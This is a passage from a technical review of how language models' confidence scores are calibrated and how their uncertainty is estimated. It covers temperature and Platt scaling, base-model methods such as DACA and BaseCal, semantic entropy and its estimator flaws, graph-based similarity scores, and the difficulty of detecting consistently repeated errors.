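- **Ensemble.** Several classifiers are trained separately and their probabilities averaged. Xiao and colleagues used five.
- **Last-layer variational inference.** Each weight in the final classifier becomes a bell curve with a learned mean and spread, while the language model keeps ordinary weights. The classifier draws a new set of weights for each pass, and Xiao and colleagues averaged 50 passes.

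Temperature scaling reduced ECE the most, followed by MC dropout and then ensembles. Last-layer variational inference increased ECE. Xiao and colleagues infer that this method captures uncertainty poorly if added only during fine-tuning.

Ensembles had worked better in earlier research on other networks. Xiao and colleagues attribute the difference to all five members starting from the same pre-trained weights, and so tending to make the same errors. Averaging reduces error less when the members' errors are correlated. If the errors of n members have equal variance and each pair has correlation ρ, averaging leaves a fraction ρ + (1 − ρ)/n of that variance. With five members, this is 20% if the errors are independent but 92% if their correlation is 0.9.

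Temperature scaling also takes less computation than ensembles or MC dropout. An ensemble of five models takes five times as much training as a single model, and ten dropout passes take ten times as much computation for every prediction. Ensembles reduce the number of mistakes, which temperature scaling cannot do. MC dropout and variational inference also reduced mistakes on HellaSWAG, but by making the probabilities more extreme, which usually led to overconfidence.

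The quantifiers generally helped more on shifted text than on familiar text. The classifiers were more miscalibrated on shifted text to begin with, so there was more for any reduction in confidence to correct. Temperature scaling could therefore help more there even though T was fitted on familiar examples, but that T may not have been the best one for shifted text.

### Training losses that affect calibration

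Xiao and colleagues trained the base version of BERT with five losses. In the formulas below, p is the probability of the right label.

**Cross-entropy** is the usual loss, −ln p.

**Brier loss** is the sum of the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the targets, which are 1 for the right label and 0 for the others.

**Label smoothing**, used here with a smoothing factor of 0.1, lowers the target for the right label from 1 to a little over 0.9 and divides the rest among the other labels. Predicting a probability near 1 then increases the loss.

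**Focal loss** is −(1 − p)^γ × ln p. Xiao and colleagues set γ to 5 when p is below 0.2 and to 3 otherwise. At p = 0.9, the factor (1 − p)^γ is 0.1³, so the loss is a thousandth of the cross-entropy loss, while at p = 0.3 it is about a third. Training therefore concentrates on examples that the classifier gets wrong.

**MMCE** (maximum mean calibration error) is a penalty added to cross-entropy. It takes the difference between confidence and correctness for each example and multiplies these differences for pairs of examples with similar confidence. If the classifier is overconfident at some confidence level, the products there are mostly positive and the penalty grows. Unlike ECE, the penalty changes smoothly with the network's weights, so training can reduce it directly.

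Focal loss, label smoothing and MMCE gave better calibration than cross-entropy and Brier loss. Cross-entropy, focal loss and MMCE did better on familiar text than on shifted text, while Brier loss and label smoothing did better on shifted text. Xiao and colleagues recommend focal loss because its ECE was competitive on both kinds of text and it had the lowest false-alarm rate in out-of-domain detection.

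Focal loss is not a proper scoring rule. With two labels, if the true probability of a label is 0.9, the expected focal loss is lowest when the classifier reports about 0.65. This push toward underconfidence helps because it counteracts the overconfidence that cross-entropy encourages in large networks. The two effects may not cancel, so a classifier trained with focal loss still needs a calibration test.

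### What remains of the recommendations

Xiao et al. (2022) recommended using the large version of ELECTRA, applying temperature scaling and training with focal loss. The model recommendation is now mainly of historical interest because it concerns encoders with at most 350 million parameters, each trained for one task in English, and most people now use chat models that write their answers. Xiao and colleagues tested only classification. They also did not vary how far the shifted data differed from the training data, so their results don't show how much shift a fitted temperature can tolerate.

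Xiao et al.'s advice on temperature scaling has held up better. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) proposes a replacement but still describes temperature scaling as widely used and often more effective than label smoothing and related training techniques. Temperature scaling also works on a model that is already trained, which matters when retraining is too expensive.

### Other ways to rescale a confidence score

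Temperature scaling as described above needs a raw score for every label. Often a developer has just one confidence score, c, for the answer the model gave. The usual approach is to fit a function from c to the probability that the answer is correct, using graded answers. Most such functions work on the log-odds, L = ln(c / (1 − c)), and convert the result back with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)):

Temperature scaling: new confidence = σ(L / T)

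Platt scaling: new confidence = σ(a × L + b)

*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) points out that temperature scaling lacks only the intercept b that Platt scaling has. Suppose a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.9 and is right 30% of the time. Raising T moves the confidence towards 0.5 but never below 0.5. Platt scaling reaches 0.30 with a = 1 and b = −3.04.

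Histogram binning sorts the scores into bins and replaces each score with the accuracy in its bin. Isotonic regression also produces a step function, but it fits the steps to the data and never decreases as the original score rises. If equal numbers of answers at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 have accuracies of 50%, 40% and 80%, it merges the first two groups, which are out of order, and assigns 0.45, 0.45 and 0.80. Beta calibration fits a smooth function, like Platt scaling, with separate weights for ln c and ln(1 − c), where c is the original score.

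In *CalArena*, the largest comparison of these methods, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) ran nearly 2,000 experiments on tabular data and images. Smooth functions did better than step functions. With two classes, the best methods on average were Platt scaling, beta calibration and a related quadratic method. With many classes, the best method was a form of matrix scaling with strong limits on its parameters, whereas ordinary matrix scaling barely improved on temperature scaling.

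Berta and colleagues ranked the methods by how much they improved the Brier score. Ranking by ECE would have favoured the step functions, some of which lowered ECE while making the predictions worse overall. The ranking is only indirect evidence for language models, which Berta and colleagues did not test.

### Rescaling chat models with graded answers

A chat model is a language model trained further to follow instructions, and this training tends to make it overconfident. On multiple-choice questions, it still works like a classifier. The developer reads the raw scores for the tokens A, B, C and D, applies softmax to those four alone, and can use temperature scaling unchanged.

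*From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) tested higher temperatures on yes-or-no questions about whether one thing directly causes another. They reduced the ECE and Brier score of Gemma-31B. Qwen2.5-72B started with a lower ECE and changed less. AUROC hardly changed for either model, and the higher temperatures did not correct wrong answers.

For other confidence scores, the standard methods are still the ones above. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) applies the usual options to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct: temperature scaling, Platt scaling, beta calibration and isotonic regression. When the score is a probability that the model writes in its answer, temperature scaling often isn't enough. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) compared methods on a small Llama model's answers to factual questions from the PopQA dataset.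 Temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 0.568 to 0.302, while Platt scaling reduced it to 0.008. This would be expected if the model was confident and usually wrong, since temperature scaling can't move a confidence from above 0.5 to below it. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the same model's raw ECE was only 0.176, and temperature scaling (0.021) did as well as Platt scaling (0.026). Histogram binning raised it to 0.232.

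*Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) also found temperature scaling generally ineffective for models that revise code. Platt scaling, isotonic regression and histogram binning gave ECEs within 0.03 of each other. On mathematics questions, *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found that isotonic regression often reduced ECE more than Platt scaling. Berta and colleagues showed that ECE favours step functions, so that result is weak evidence for choosing isotonic regression, and Platt scaling is the safer default for a single confidence score.

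Confidence scores can have a good ECE after rescaling and still be uninformative. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) fitted a temperature of about 48 to a model's stated confidence on medical exam questions. The stated values ran from 0.5 to 1, and after rescaling they all lay between 0.50 and 0.62. Rescaling did not change their order, so it did not help anyone decide which answers to reject.

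### Using the base model when there are no graded answers

All of these methods need graded answers, which are expensive in fields such as medicine. Several recent methods avoid grading by using the base model, the version of a chat model before its later training. Base models are often better calibrated than chat models, so their probabilities can replace the missing grades.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, introduce Disagreement-Aware Confidence Alignment (DACA). This method fits the chat model's temperature so that its probabilities on multiple-choice questions match the base model's as closely as possible, using only questions where both models choose the same option. Including questions where they disagree makes the chat model underconfident. Suppose there are two options, and the chat model picks A while the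 base model gives A a probability of only 0.3. No temperature can bring the chat model's probability for A below 0.5, so the closest match is at an infinite temperature. The base model's 0.3 is also the wrong target, because the chat model is usually more accurate.

On MMLU, DACA reduced the average ECE of Gemma-3-12B-Instruct from 23.7% to 8.6%. Temperature scaling reached 9.7%, though it used only a small labelled set for each subject. The reference model can also come from a different developer. With a Gemma base model as the reference, GPT-4o's ECE on medical questions fell from 21.2% to 7.0%.

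DACA discards questions on which a chat model and its base model disagree. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *SupportCal* that, for the median chat model, these make up 29% of medical questions and 47% of mathematics questions. SupportCal keeps them but gives them less weight. If the base model assigns a probability of 0.45 to its own choice and 0.40 to the chat model's, the relative support for the chat model's choice is 0.40/0.45, or 0.89. SupportCal multiplies this by the average support from other base models of similar size. If that average is 0.8, the question gets a weight of 0.71, compared with 1 for a question on which the two models agree.

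Across twelve chat models on the medical questions, the average ECE was 31.9% without rescaling, 6.7% with DACA and 5.1% with SupportCal. The benefit was smaller when six models classified the sentiment of tweets, a task similar to one in Xiao et al. (2022). ECE on the tweets was 16.6% with DACA and 15.1% with SupportCal.

### BaseCal

DACA needs both models to choose from the same short list, so it does not suit free-form answers. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, take the confidence score from the base model itself. They describe two versions:

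1. **BaseCal-ReEval.** The chat model writes an answer. The base model then reads the question and that answer, and computes the probability it would have given to each token. The average of these probabilities is the confidence score.
2. **BaseCal-Proj.** Running a second model for every answer is expensive. Before a language model computes token probabilities, its last layer represents the text so far as a list of numbers, called a hidden state. BaseCal-Proj learns a linear function that converts the chat model's hidden states into the base model's, using up to 10,000 questions without correct answers. In use, it converts each hidden state and passes it through only the base model's output layer to get the probabilities.

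Neither version changes the chat model's answers. The table gives the ECE for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The raw score is the chat model's average token probability. All the datasets except MMLU require free-form answers.

| Dataset | Raw | BaseCal-ReEval | BaseCal-Proj | Temperature scaling with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.173 | 0.031 | 0.039 | 0.023 |
| Natural Questions | 0.453 | 0.246 | 0.249 | 0.046 |
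| WebQuestions | 0.383 | 0.187 | 0.209 | 0.093 |
| SQuAD | 0.526 | 0.296 | 0.313 | 0.091 |
| MMLU | 0.107 | 0.038 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Tan and colleagues report that BaseCal-ReEval reduces ECE by 43% on average compared with the best earlier methods that need no labels, and that BaseCal-Proj reduces it by 35%. The results depend on the base model being well calibrated on the questions being asked, which was roughly true for TriviaQA and MMLU. On Natural Questions and SQuAD, ECE was still 0.25 to 0.31, which is too high to read the score as a probability. Larger models did better. For the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model on TriviaQA, BaseCal-ReEval reduced ECE from 0.209 to 0.044.

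BaseCal can also improve discrimination, because it replaces the scores instead of rescaling them. On MMLU, BaseCal-ReEval and temperature scaling with labels had nearly the same ECE for the Llama model, but the Brier score was 0.147 for BaseCal-ReEval and 0.202 for temperature scaling. Both methods score the same answers, so most of the difference must come from how well they separate right answers from wrong ones.

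Tan and colleagues also tested the methods under distribution shift, by fitting each on one of the four free-form datasets and using it on another. For the Llama model, the ECE of temperature scaling rose by an average of 0.089, while that of BaseCal-Proj hardly changed. They count this as a clear advantage for BaseCal, but temperature scaling still had the lower average error after the shift. On the datasets the methods were fitted on, its average ECE was about 0.06, compared with 0.20 for BaseCal-Proj, so the increase brought it to only about 0.15. A developer with graded answers from a related task should probably still use them, and check the result on a few dozen graded answers from the new task.

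BaseCal has been tested on short factual answers and multiple-choice questions, not on long texts or complex reasoning. Both versions need the chat model's base model, which is not available for closed models such as GPT-4o, and BaseCal-Proj also needs the chat model's hidden states. DACA can use another developer's open base model as the reference for a closed chat model, but the closed model's developer must still provide the probabilities of the answer options. When the developer provides only text and no base model, users have to get a confidence score by comparing several sampled answers or prompting the model for a score.

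## Measuring uncertainty over meanings in free-form answers: Kuhn et al. (2023) and after

Free-form questions come with no list of possible answers, and the same answer can be worded in many ways. Kuhn et al. (2023) therefore sample several answers to each question, group those that mean the same, and measure how widely the model's probability spreads over the groups. This uncertainty score, called semantic entropy, needs only one unmodified model and no graded answers.

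### The algorithm

Semantic entropy takes three steps:

1. **Sample.** The model answers the question M times, choosing tokens at random according to its probabilities. The program records each answer and its probability.
2. **Group.** A smaller model decides which answers have the same meaning.
3. **Compute the entropy.** The program adds up the probabilities within each group and takes the entropy of the totals.

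In symbols, where c is a meaning and s a particular wording:

p(c | x) = Σ p(s | x), summed over the wordings s that have meaning c

SE(x) = −Σ p(c | x) log p(c | x), summed over the meanings c

The second step, grouping answers by meaning, was new. Two answers go into the same group if each entails the other, so that neither could be true without the other. Kuhn and colleagues test this with a version of DeBERTa trained to classify whether one sentence follows from another. They first attach the question to both answers, because "Paris" alone is not a statement and so entails nothing. As answers to "What is the capital of France?", "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" entail each other. Requiring entailment in both directions keeps a vague answer separate from a more precise one.

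The program compares each new answer with the first member of every existing group. The answer joins a group if the test succeeds in both directions, and starts a new group if the test fails for all of them. This shortcut assumes that if A means the same as B and B the same as C, then A means the same as C. DeBERTa's judgments aren't always consistent in this way, so the groups can depend on the order of the answers. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge this but saw few problems from it in practice.

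In their Paris example, the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. Over the three wordings, the entropy is

−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.94

Grouping the first two gives meanings with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to

−(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.33

If the second answer had been "Rome", there would have been nothing to group, and the entropy would have stayed at 0.94.

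### Estimating the entropy from a few samples

The definition sums over every meaning the model could express, but ten samples contain only some of them. Kuhn and colleagues therefore give an estimate, in which C is the set of groups from the second step and |C| is their number:

SE(x) ≈ −(1 / |C|) × Σ log p(C_i | x), summed over the groups

Kuhn et al. (2023) call this estimate unbiased, but it gives the wrong value for their own example. With one term for each distinct group, the estimate is −(ln 0.9 + ln 0.1) / 2 = 1.20, while the correct entropy is 0.33. The entropy of two groups can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69. The estimate is too high because London gets half the weight in the average, although the model gives that answer only one time in ten.

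Averaging over the sampled answers instead of the groups fixes this. Suppose nine of ten samples mean Paris and one means London. Each sample contributes −ln of its group's probability, so the average is (9 × 0.105 + 2.303) / 10, or 0.33.

Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models*, call the version that Kuhn and colleagues implemented improper. They argue that one can sample answers but not meanings, although sampling an answer and looking up its group does sample a meaning. The more basic problem is that the formula needs each group's probability, which is unknown because the sample never contains every wording. They instead estimate each group's probability as its share of the samples, then apply the ordinary entropy formula to those shares. They report that this predicts errors better, so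 the flaw probably made the 2023 results look slightly worse than they should have.

The three original authors adopted a similar definition themselves when they returned to the method with Jannik Kossen. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, give two versions:

- **Standard.** Add up the answer probabilities in each group, divide by the total over all groups so that the results sum to 1, and take −Σ P log P.
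- **Discrete.** Use the share of samples in each group as P. This needs only the text of the answers.

The division matters because length-adjusted probabilities can add up to more than 1. Three wordings of one answer, for example, might have adjusted probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, which add up to 2.4. The two versions performed about equally well. Anyone implementing semantic entropy today should use either of them instead of the 2023 formula.

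### The 2023 experiments

Kuhn and colleagues tested four sizes of OPT, an openly available base model, from 2.7 to 30 billion parameters. They used about 8,000 questions each from CoQA, where the model answers questions about a paragraph it is given, and TriviaQA, where it answers trivia questions without any supporting text. For each question, the model produced one answer for grading and, in the main results, ten samples for estimating the entropy.

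They compared semantic entropy with several other scores:

- the entropy over wordings, with and without an adjustment for length
- the average word overlap between the sampled answers
- P(True), which asks the model whether a proposed answer is true
- the number of distinct meanings among the samples

The table shows the main results for the largest model.

| | TriviaQA | CoQA |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50.6% | 82.3% |
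| AUROC of semantic entropy | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| AUROC of length-adjusted entropy over wordings | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| AUROC of the number of distinct meanings | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Distinct meanings when the main answer was right | 1.89 | 1.27 |
| Distinct meanings when it was wrong | 3.89 | 1.77 |

Semantic entropy performed best on both datasets, but it beat length-adjusted entropy by only 0.01 to 0.03. Most TriviaQA answers are a word or a short phrase, so there is little variation in wording to remove, and counting distinct meanings did nearly as well on that dataset. P(True) did much worse, though Kuhn and colleagues had to run it on smaller models and with fewer examples in the prompt than its inventors had used. Semantic entropy's lead over length-adjusted entropy grew with the number of samples, because more samples contain more duplicates for the grouping step to merge.

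The result also depends on the sampling temperature. This is the same T as in temperature scaling, but it applies to every token as the model writes. At a high temperature the model gives more varied answers and makes more mistakes, while at a low one it repeats the same answer. AUROC was highest at 0.5 on both datasets. At 1.5, many CoQA answers were nonsensical strings of words from the paragraph, and only 61 of 100 grouping decisions checked by hand were correct. Length-adjusted entropy did better than semantic entropy at that temperature. Farquhar and colleagues, working with chat models, sampled at a temperature of 1 while excluding unlikely tokens, and found that the method was not particularly sensitive to such details.

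Two manual checks support the 2023 results. Kuhn and colleagues labelled whether answers meant the same thing in 300 examples per dataset, and DeBERTa's judgements matched theirs on about 93% of examples for TriviaQA and 95% for CoQA. They also graded 200 answers per dataset to test their automatic grading, which counted an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L overlap with the reference was above 0.3. The automatic grades matched theirs 96% of the time on TriviaQA and 89% on CoQA.

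The choice of grading rule hardly affected the TriviaQA results. On CoQA, however, requiring an exact match reduced the AUROC of semantic entropy to 0.675, almost the same as the 0.673 of length-adjusted entropy, so the CoQA results are only weak evidence that grouping answers by meaning helps.

### What an AUROC of 0.83 leaves open

Kuhn and colleagues chose AUROC over the Brier score because they considered the total probability of a meaning intractable, whereas entropy can be estimated by averaging over random answers. But the probability of a meaning can be estimated the same way. If each random answer scores 1 when it has that meaning and 0 when it doesn't, the expected score is the meaning's probability, so the share of sampled answers with that meaning is an unbiased estimate of it.

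Kuhn et al. used AUROC, so they tested discrimination and not calibration. A user who sees an entropy of 0.33 doesn't know the chance that the answer is correct, and that chance may well differ between an easy dataset and a hard one.

### From groups to a confidence score

The simplest way to get a probability is to give the most common answer and use its share of the samples as the confidence score. If 35 of 50 samples mean Lisbon, the answer is Lisbon and the raw confidence is 0.70. The developer can then rescale this score on held-out questions, like any other single confidence score. *Uncertainty Distillation* (2025) starts this way. It samples answers, groups them by meaning and corrects the shares on held-out data, rather than assuming that the raw share is a meaningful probability.

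Several details affect the share:

- **Temperature.** Sampling below a temperature of 1 exaggerates the model's preferences. If two one-token answers have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, a temperature of 0.5 turns them into 0.69 and 0.31. The best temperature for AUROC is therefore not necessarily a good one for reading shares as probabilities.
- **Number of samples.** If the true probability is 0.7, the share has a standard error of 0.14 with ten samples and 0.06 with fifty.
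- **Unanimous answers.** A share of 1 has infinite log-odds, so the developer has to move it slightly below 1 before using Platt scaling.

The share of the largest group is also too high on average, because the program picks the group after counting the samples. If a model gives each of two answers with probability 0.50, the one that appears more often will have an average share of 0.62 in ten samples and 0.56 in fifty.

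Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, remove this bias by splitting the samples. They use one half to choose the answer and the other half to measure how often the model gives it. This frequency is an unbiased estimate of the chosen answer's probability, but it can fall below the probability of the model's most likely answer if the first half led to a different choice. The biased and unbiased estimates are nearly equal when one answer clearly dominates.

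### Are the shares already calibrated?

Whether the share needs rescaling depends on how the model was trained. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled 50 answers per question at a temperature of 1 and compared the share of answers in the largest group with how often that group's answer was correct. They ran more than 650 tests on models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using trivia, hard factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems. Base models were nearly always well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and small base models did as well as large ones.

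This is surprising, because nothing in a base model's training refers to the meaning of whole answers. Nakkiran and colleagues explain it through the training loss. Suppose a model gives its most probable meaning a probability of 0.7 on many questions, and that meaning is right 60% of the time. Lowering that probability to 0.6 would reduce this part of the expected log loss from 0.696 to 0.673. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no such adjustment would reduce its loss. If an adjustment like this were easy to learn, the model should already have learned it during training.

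The network produces one token at a time, so to reduce the probability of every Paris-type answer, it has to adjust its first token, before the wording is fixed. This adjustment is easy to learn only if the network can predict from the question alone how its answers will be distributed over meanings. Nakkiran and colleagues have only partial proofs for this part of the argument, but it led to two predictions they could test.

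One prediction was that step-by-step reasoning can spoil calibration, because the model can't predict its final answer before working through the problem. Base models were underconfident on mathematics when they reasoned first. On the easier problems, the most common final answer was almost always right, but many samples reached other answers, so its share was well below 100%. The same models were calibrated when they had to answer immediately. Nakkiran and colleagues also trained small add-ons to predict the distribution of a model's final answers from the question. Models for which this was easy to learn were better calibrated.

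The other prediction was that later training can worsen calibration if it uses a loss that doesn't reward accurate probabilities. They compared three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The base version and a version trained to imitate example responses were fairly well calibrated, but a third, trained further on preferences between responses, was clearly miscalibrated. The other chat models typically erred toward overconfidence.

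Wang and colleagues found the same fault, in severe form, in the commercial models they tested in 2026. They sampled 50 answers per question and used GPT-5.4 to group them. The table gives each model's accuracy and the expected calibration error (ECE) of the largest group's share on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions from many fields.

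| Model | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA ECE | HLE accuracy | HLE ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 33.6% | 0.20 | 10.1% | 0.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.2% | 0.35 | 20.5% | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.9% | 0.18 | 15.1% | 0.54 |
| Grok 4.20 (non-reasoning) | 22.9% | 0.36 | 6.9% | 0.60 |
| Mistral Large | 26.0% | 0.52 | 5.3% | 0.69 |

Splitting the samples reduced ECE in all 15 combinations of model and dataset, but never by more than 0.02. The remaining error can't come from having too few samples. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, gave its most common SimpleQA answer in 84% of samples on average but was right on 48% of the questions. In 12 of the 15 combinations, the split-sample share still had a lower ECE than the confidence the models stated in words.

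If a base model gives short answers, a developer can therefore use the raw share as a probability after a quick check. For a chat model, the developer needs to rescale the share using graded answers first. Rescaling won't fix the scores for questions with several right answers, where agreement is low even if every sample is correct.

### Longer answers

Farquhar and colleagues narrowed the claim about what semantic entropy detects to what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change from one random draw to another. For example, when asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model might sometimes name the right protein mutation, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D.

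They also tested semantic entropy more widely than in 2023, using six chat models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families and five datasets covering trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, web searches and simple mathematics. They grouped answers by meaning with GPT-3.5 instead of DeBERTa. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, the AUROC was 0.790 for semantic entropy, 0.691 for entropy over wordings and 0.698 for P(True). A classifier trained on the models' hidden states to predict errors reached 0.687, and did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset than the test questions.

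The lead over entropy on wordings was about 0.10, several times larger than in 2023. The answers were full sentences of about 96 characters, which can be reworded in many more ways than short answers, so grouping by meaning should help more. But the models and the grading also changed, so answer length may not explain the whole difference.

Grouping can also go wrong. A Llama 2 model, asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, answered "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others. The grouping step separated these answers because the year alone doesn't entail the date. The entropy was therefore high, even though all the answers agreed with the reference, 1998. Whether the difference matters depends on what the user wanted to know. Hu and colleagues also warn that grouping by meaning introduces its own errors.

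A paragraph creates a further problem, because two accurate biographies of the same person may mention different facts. Farquhar and colleagues handle long text in five steps:

1. Split the text into individual factual claims.
2. For each claim, have a language model write questions that the claim would answer.
3. Have the original model answer each question three more times.
4. Compute the semantic entropy of those answers together with the original claim.
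5. Average the result over the questions for that claim.

They tried this on 150 claims, each labelled true or false, from GPT-4's biographies of 21 little-known people. The discrete version had a higher AUROC than P(True) or asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. P(True) gave slightly higher accuracy once the system rejected more than the most doubtful 20% of claims. This shows that the procedure can work, but the sample is too small to show how reliable it is.

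### Graded similarity instead of groups

Grouping answers by meaning requires a yes-or-no decision about whether two answers are equivalent, but some answers, such as "Olympia" and "Greece", are related without being equivalent. *Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) instead measures how similar each pair of answers is. Its best version uses DeBERTa to estimate the probability that each answer entails the other, then averages the two probabilities. The averages, which lie between 0 and 1, serve as the link weights in a network of answers.

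One score, Deg, is based on each answer's average similarity to all the samples, itself included. Suppose a model names the city of which Zeus was patron and gives three answers: "Olympia", "Olympia, Greece" and "Corinth". If the first two have a similarity of 0.9 and the other pairs 0.1, the averages are:

- Olympia: (1 + 0.9 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.67
- Olympia, Greece: (0.9 + 1 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.67
- Corinth: (0.1 + 0.1 + 1) / 3 = 0.40

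The uncertainty for the question is one minus the mean of these averages, or 0.42. Unlike semantic entropy, Deg also indicates which answer to trust. The averages lie between 0 and 1 but are not probabilities of being correct, so they still need rescaling. Lin and colleagues report that a simple rescaling makes them match accuracy.

Another score, EigV, is a continuous count of meanings. It comes from the eigenvalues λ of a matrix that describes the network, the normalized graph Laplacian:

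EigV = Σ max(0, 1 − λ_k)

If the similarity between answers is 1 within each group and 0 between groups, EigV equals the number of groups. For the three answers above, it is about 1.8. A third score, Ecc, uses the eigenvectors of the same matrix to represent the answers as points and measures how far they lie from their centre.

Lin and colleagues judged the scores by the accuracy of the answers left after a user rejects the most uncertain ones, averaged over all rejection rates. For a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on TriviaQA, rejecting at random gave 61%, semantic entropy 79% and Deg 85%, while knowing exactly which answers were right would have given 87%. Even three samples per question produced a large improvement. For Llama 2 on the same questions, semantic entropy was slightly better than Deg, at 94% against 93%. The comparison used the 2023 version of semantic entropy, so the faulty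 estimator may explain part of its deficit.

*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) later compared 21 methods on trivia, school mathematics and programming problems, using five models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-V3 families. The graph-based scores Deg and EigV performed best overall across measures of ranking, calibration and coverage. They also need only the text of the answers, which makes them a sensible first choice for a closed model. But the results depended on the task and on whether the model reasoned before answering, so testing a few methods on the intended questions is still worthwhile.

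### Searching for different answers

Random sampling can miss an alternative answer. If a model gives a particular wrong answer 10% of the time, ten samples will miss it 35% of the time. Aichberger and colleagues instead search for alternatives deliberately. They start from one answer and use DeBERTa to find the tokens that contribute most to its meaning. In "Albert Einstein proposed the theory of relativity", replacing "Einstein" with "Schweitzer" changes the meaning, while replacing "proposed" with "introduced" does not. Their method looks for replacements that would change the meaning and are fairly probable under the language model, which then generates the rest of the answer.

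Answers found in this way are more varied than ordinary samples, so counting them equally would exaggerate the uncertainty. Aichberger and colleagues therefore weight each answer by p/q, where p is its probability under the model and q is the probability that the search produces it. An answer with p = 0.05 and q = 0.25 gets a weight of 0.2. They report that their method detects errors better than earlier methods, with less computation. It needs token probabilities, so it doesn't work with models that provide only text.

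### Models that repeat the same wrong answer

All these methods treat agreement as a sign that the answer is right. If a model has learned a common misconception, it may give the same wrong answer every time. The semantic entropy is then zero and the share of the largest group is 1. Farquhar and colleagues say their method is not meant to detect such errors, but these errors are common. According to *Semantic Energy* (2025), nearly half of the unanimous answers are wrong in some datasets.

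Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied these errors separately. They counted a model's wrong main answer as a consistent error if 15 further samples all had the same meaning. They measured how well each method distinguished right answers from consistent errors and from all other errors, using four models and questions from TriviaQA and SciQ, a science dataset.

| Method | AUROC, consistent errors | AUROC, other errors |
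|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Token probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| P(True) | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Classifier on the model's hidden states | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| Same, plus a second model's hidden states | 0.81–0.93 | 0.89–0.98 |

Semantic entropy fails on consistent errors almost by definition. Every such error has an entropy at or near zero, so a right answer can hardly score lower, and any right answer with some variation scores worse. More importantly, Tan and colleagues counted how often these errors occur in nine Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of consistent ones stayed level or rose slightly. As models improve, a growing share of their remaining errors will therefore be consistent ones, which can't be detected by checking whether answers agree. Ou and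 colleagues found that larger models have lower uncertainty scores under every method they tested, but Tan and colleagues' results suggest that a lower score isn't always a reason for more trust.

Rescaling can lower the confidence of all unanimous answers to match their average accuracy, but it can't indicate which of them are wrong.

A second model can help because different models tend to repeat different mistakes. When Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same one in only 9.6% of cases. Tan and colleagues pass the first model's answer through a second model and train a small classifier on the second model's hidden states. They then combine its score with the score from a similar classifier on the first model. The combined score gave the best results on consistent errors, especially when the second model was larger and from another developer. But the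 classifiers need graded answers for training and lose accuracy on a different dataset.

### The cost of sampling

Ten samples take about ten times as much computation as one answer. Grouping adds at most 45 comparisons, each in two directions, but these take little computation because the entailment model is small and ten answers usually fall into only a few groups. Kuhn et al. found no significant gain from more than ten samples when ranking answers by entropy. Nakkiran et al. and Wang et al. used 50 samples to measure calibration, which for SimpleQA alone meant more than 200,000 answers per model.

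Checking long text takes even more computation. The biographies that Farquhar and colleagues tested contained about seven claims each. With two questions per claim and three answers per question, checking one biography would require generating about 42 extra answers, as well as extracting the claims and writing the questions.

A semantic entropy probe is a small classifier that estimates from a model's hidden states whether the semantic entropy would be high, which avoids sampling at the time of use. Ou and colleagues list it among the methods that need only a single pass but require training and access to the model's internals. The developer still has to sample answers to produce the training data, but only once. Because the probe is trained to predict semantic entropy and not correctness, its training does not teach it to flag an error that the model repeats every time.

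## Asking the model how confident it is

A developer can also ask the model itself how likely its answer is to be correct. This takes one extra line in the prompt or one extra request, so it costs much less than comparing ten or fifty samples. There are three common ways to ask:

| Method | Sample prompt | What the developer reads | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | Question: What is the capital of Australia? Proposed answer: Canberra. Is the proposed answer (A) true or (B) false? | The probability of the token "A" | Token probabilities, or many repeated requests |
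| P(IK) | How confident are you that you could answer this question: What is the capital of Australia? | The output of a small trained add-on, or a percentage in the reply | The model's weights for the add-on, only text for the percentage |
| Verbalized confidence | What is the capital of Australia? Give your best guess and the probability (0 to 1) that it is right. | The number in the reply | Only text |

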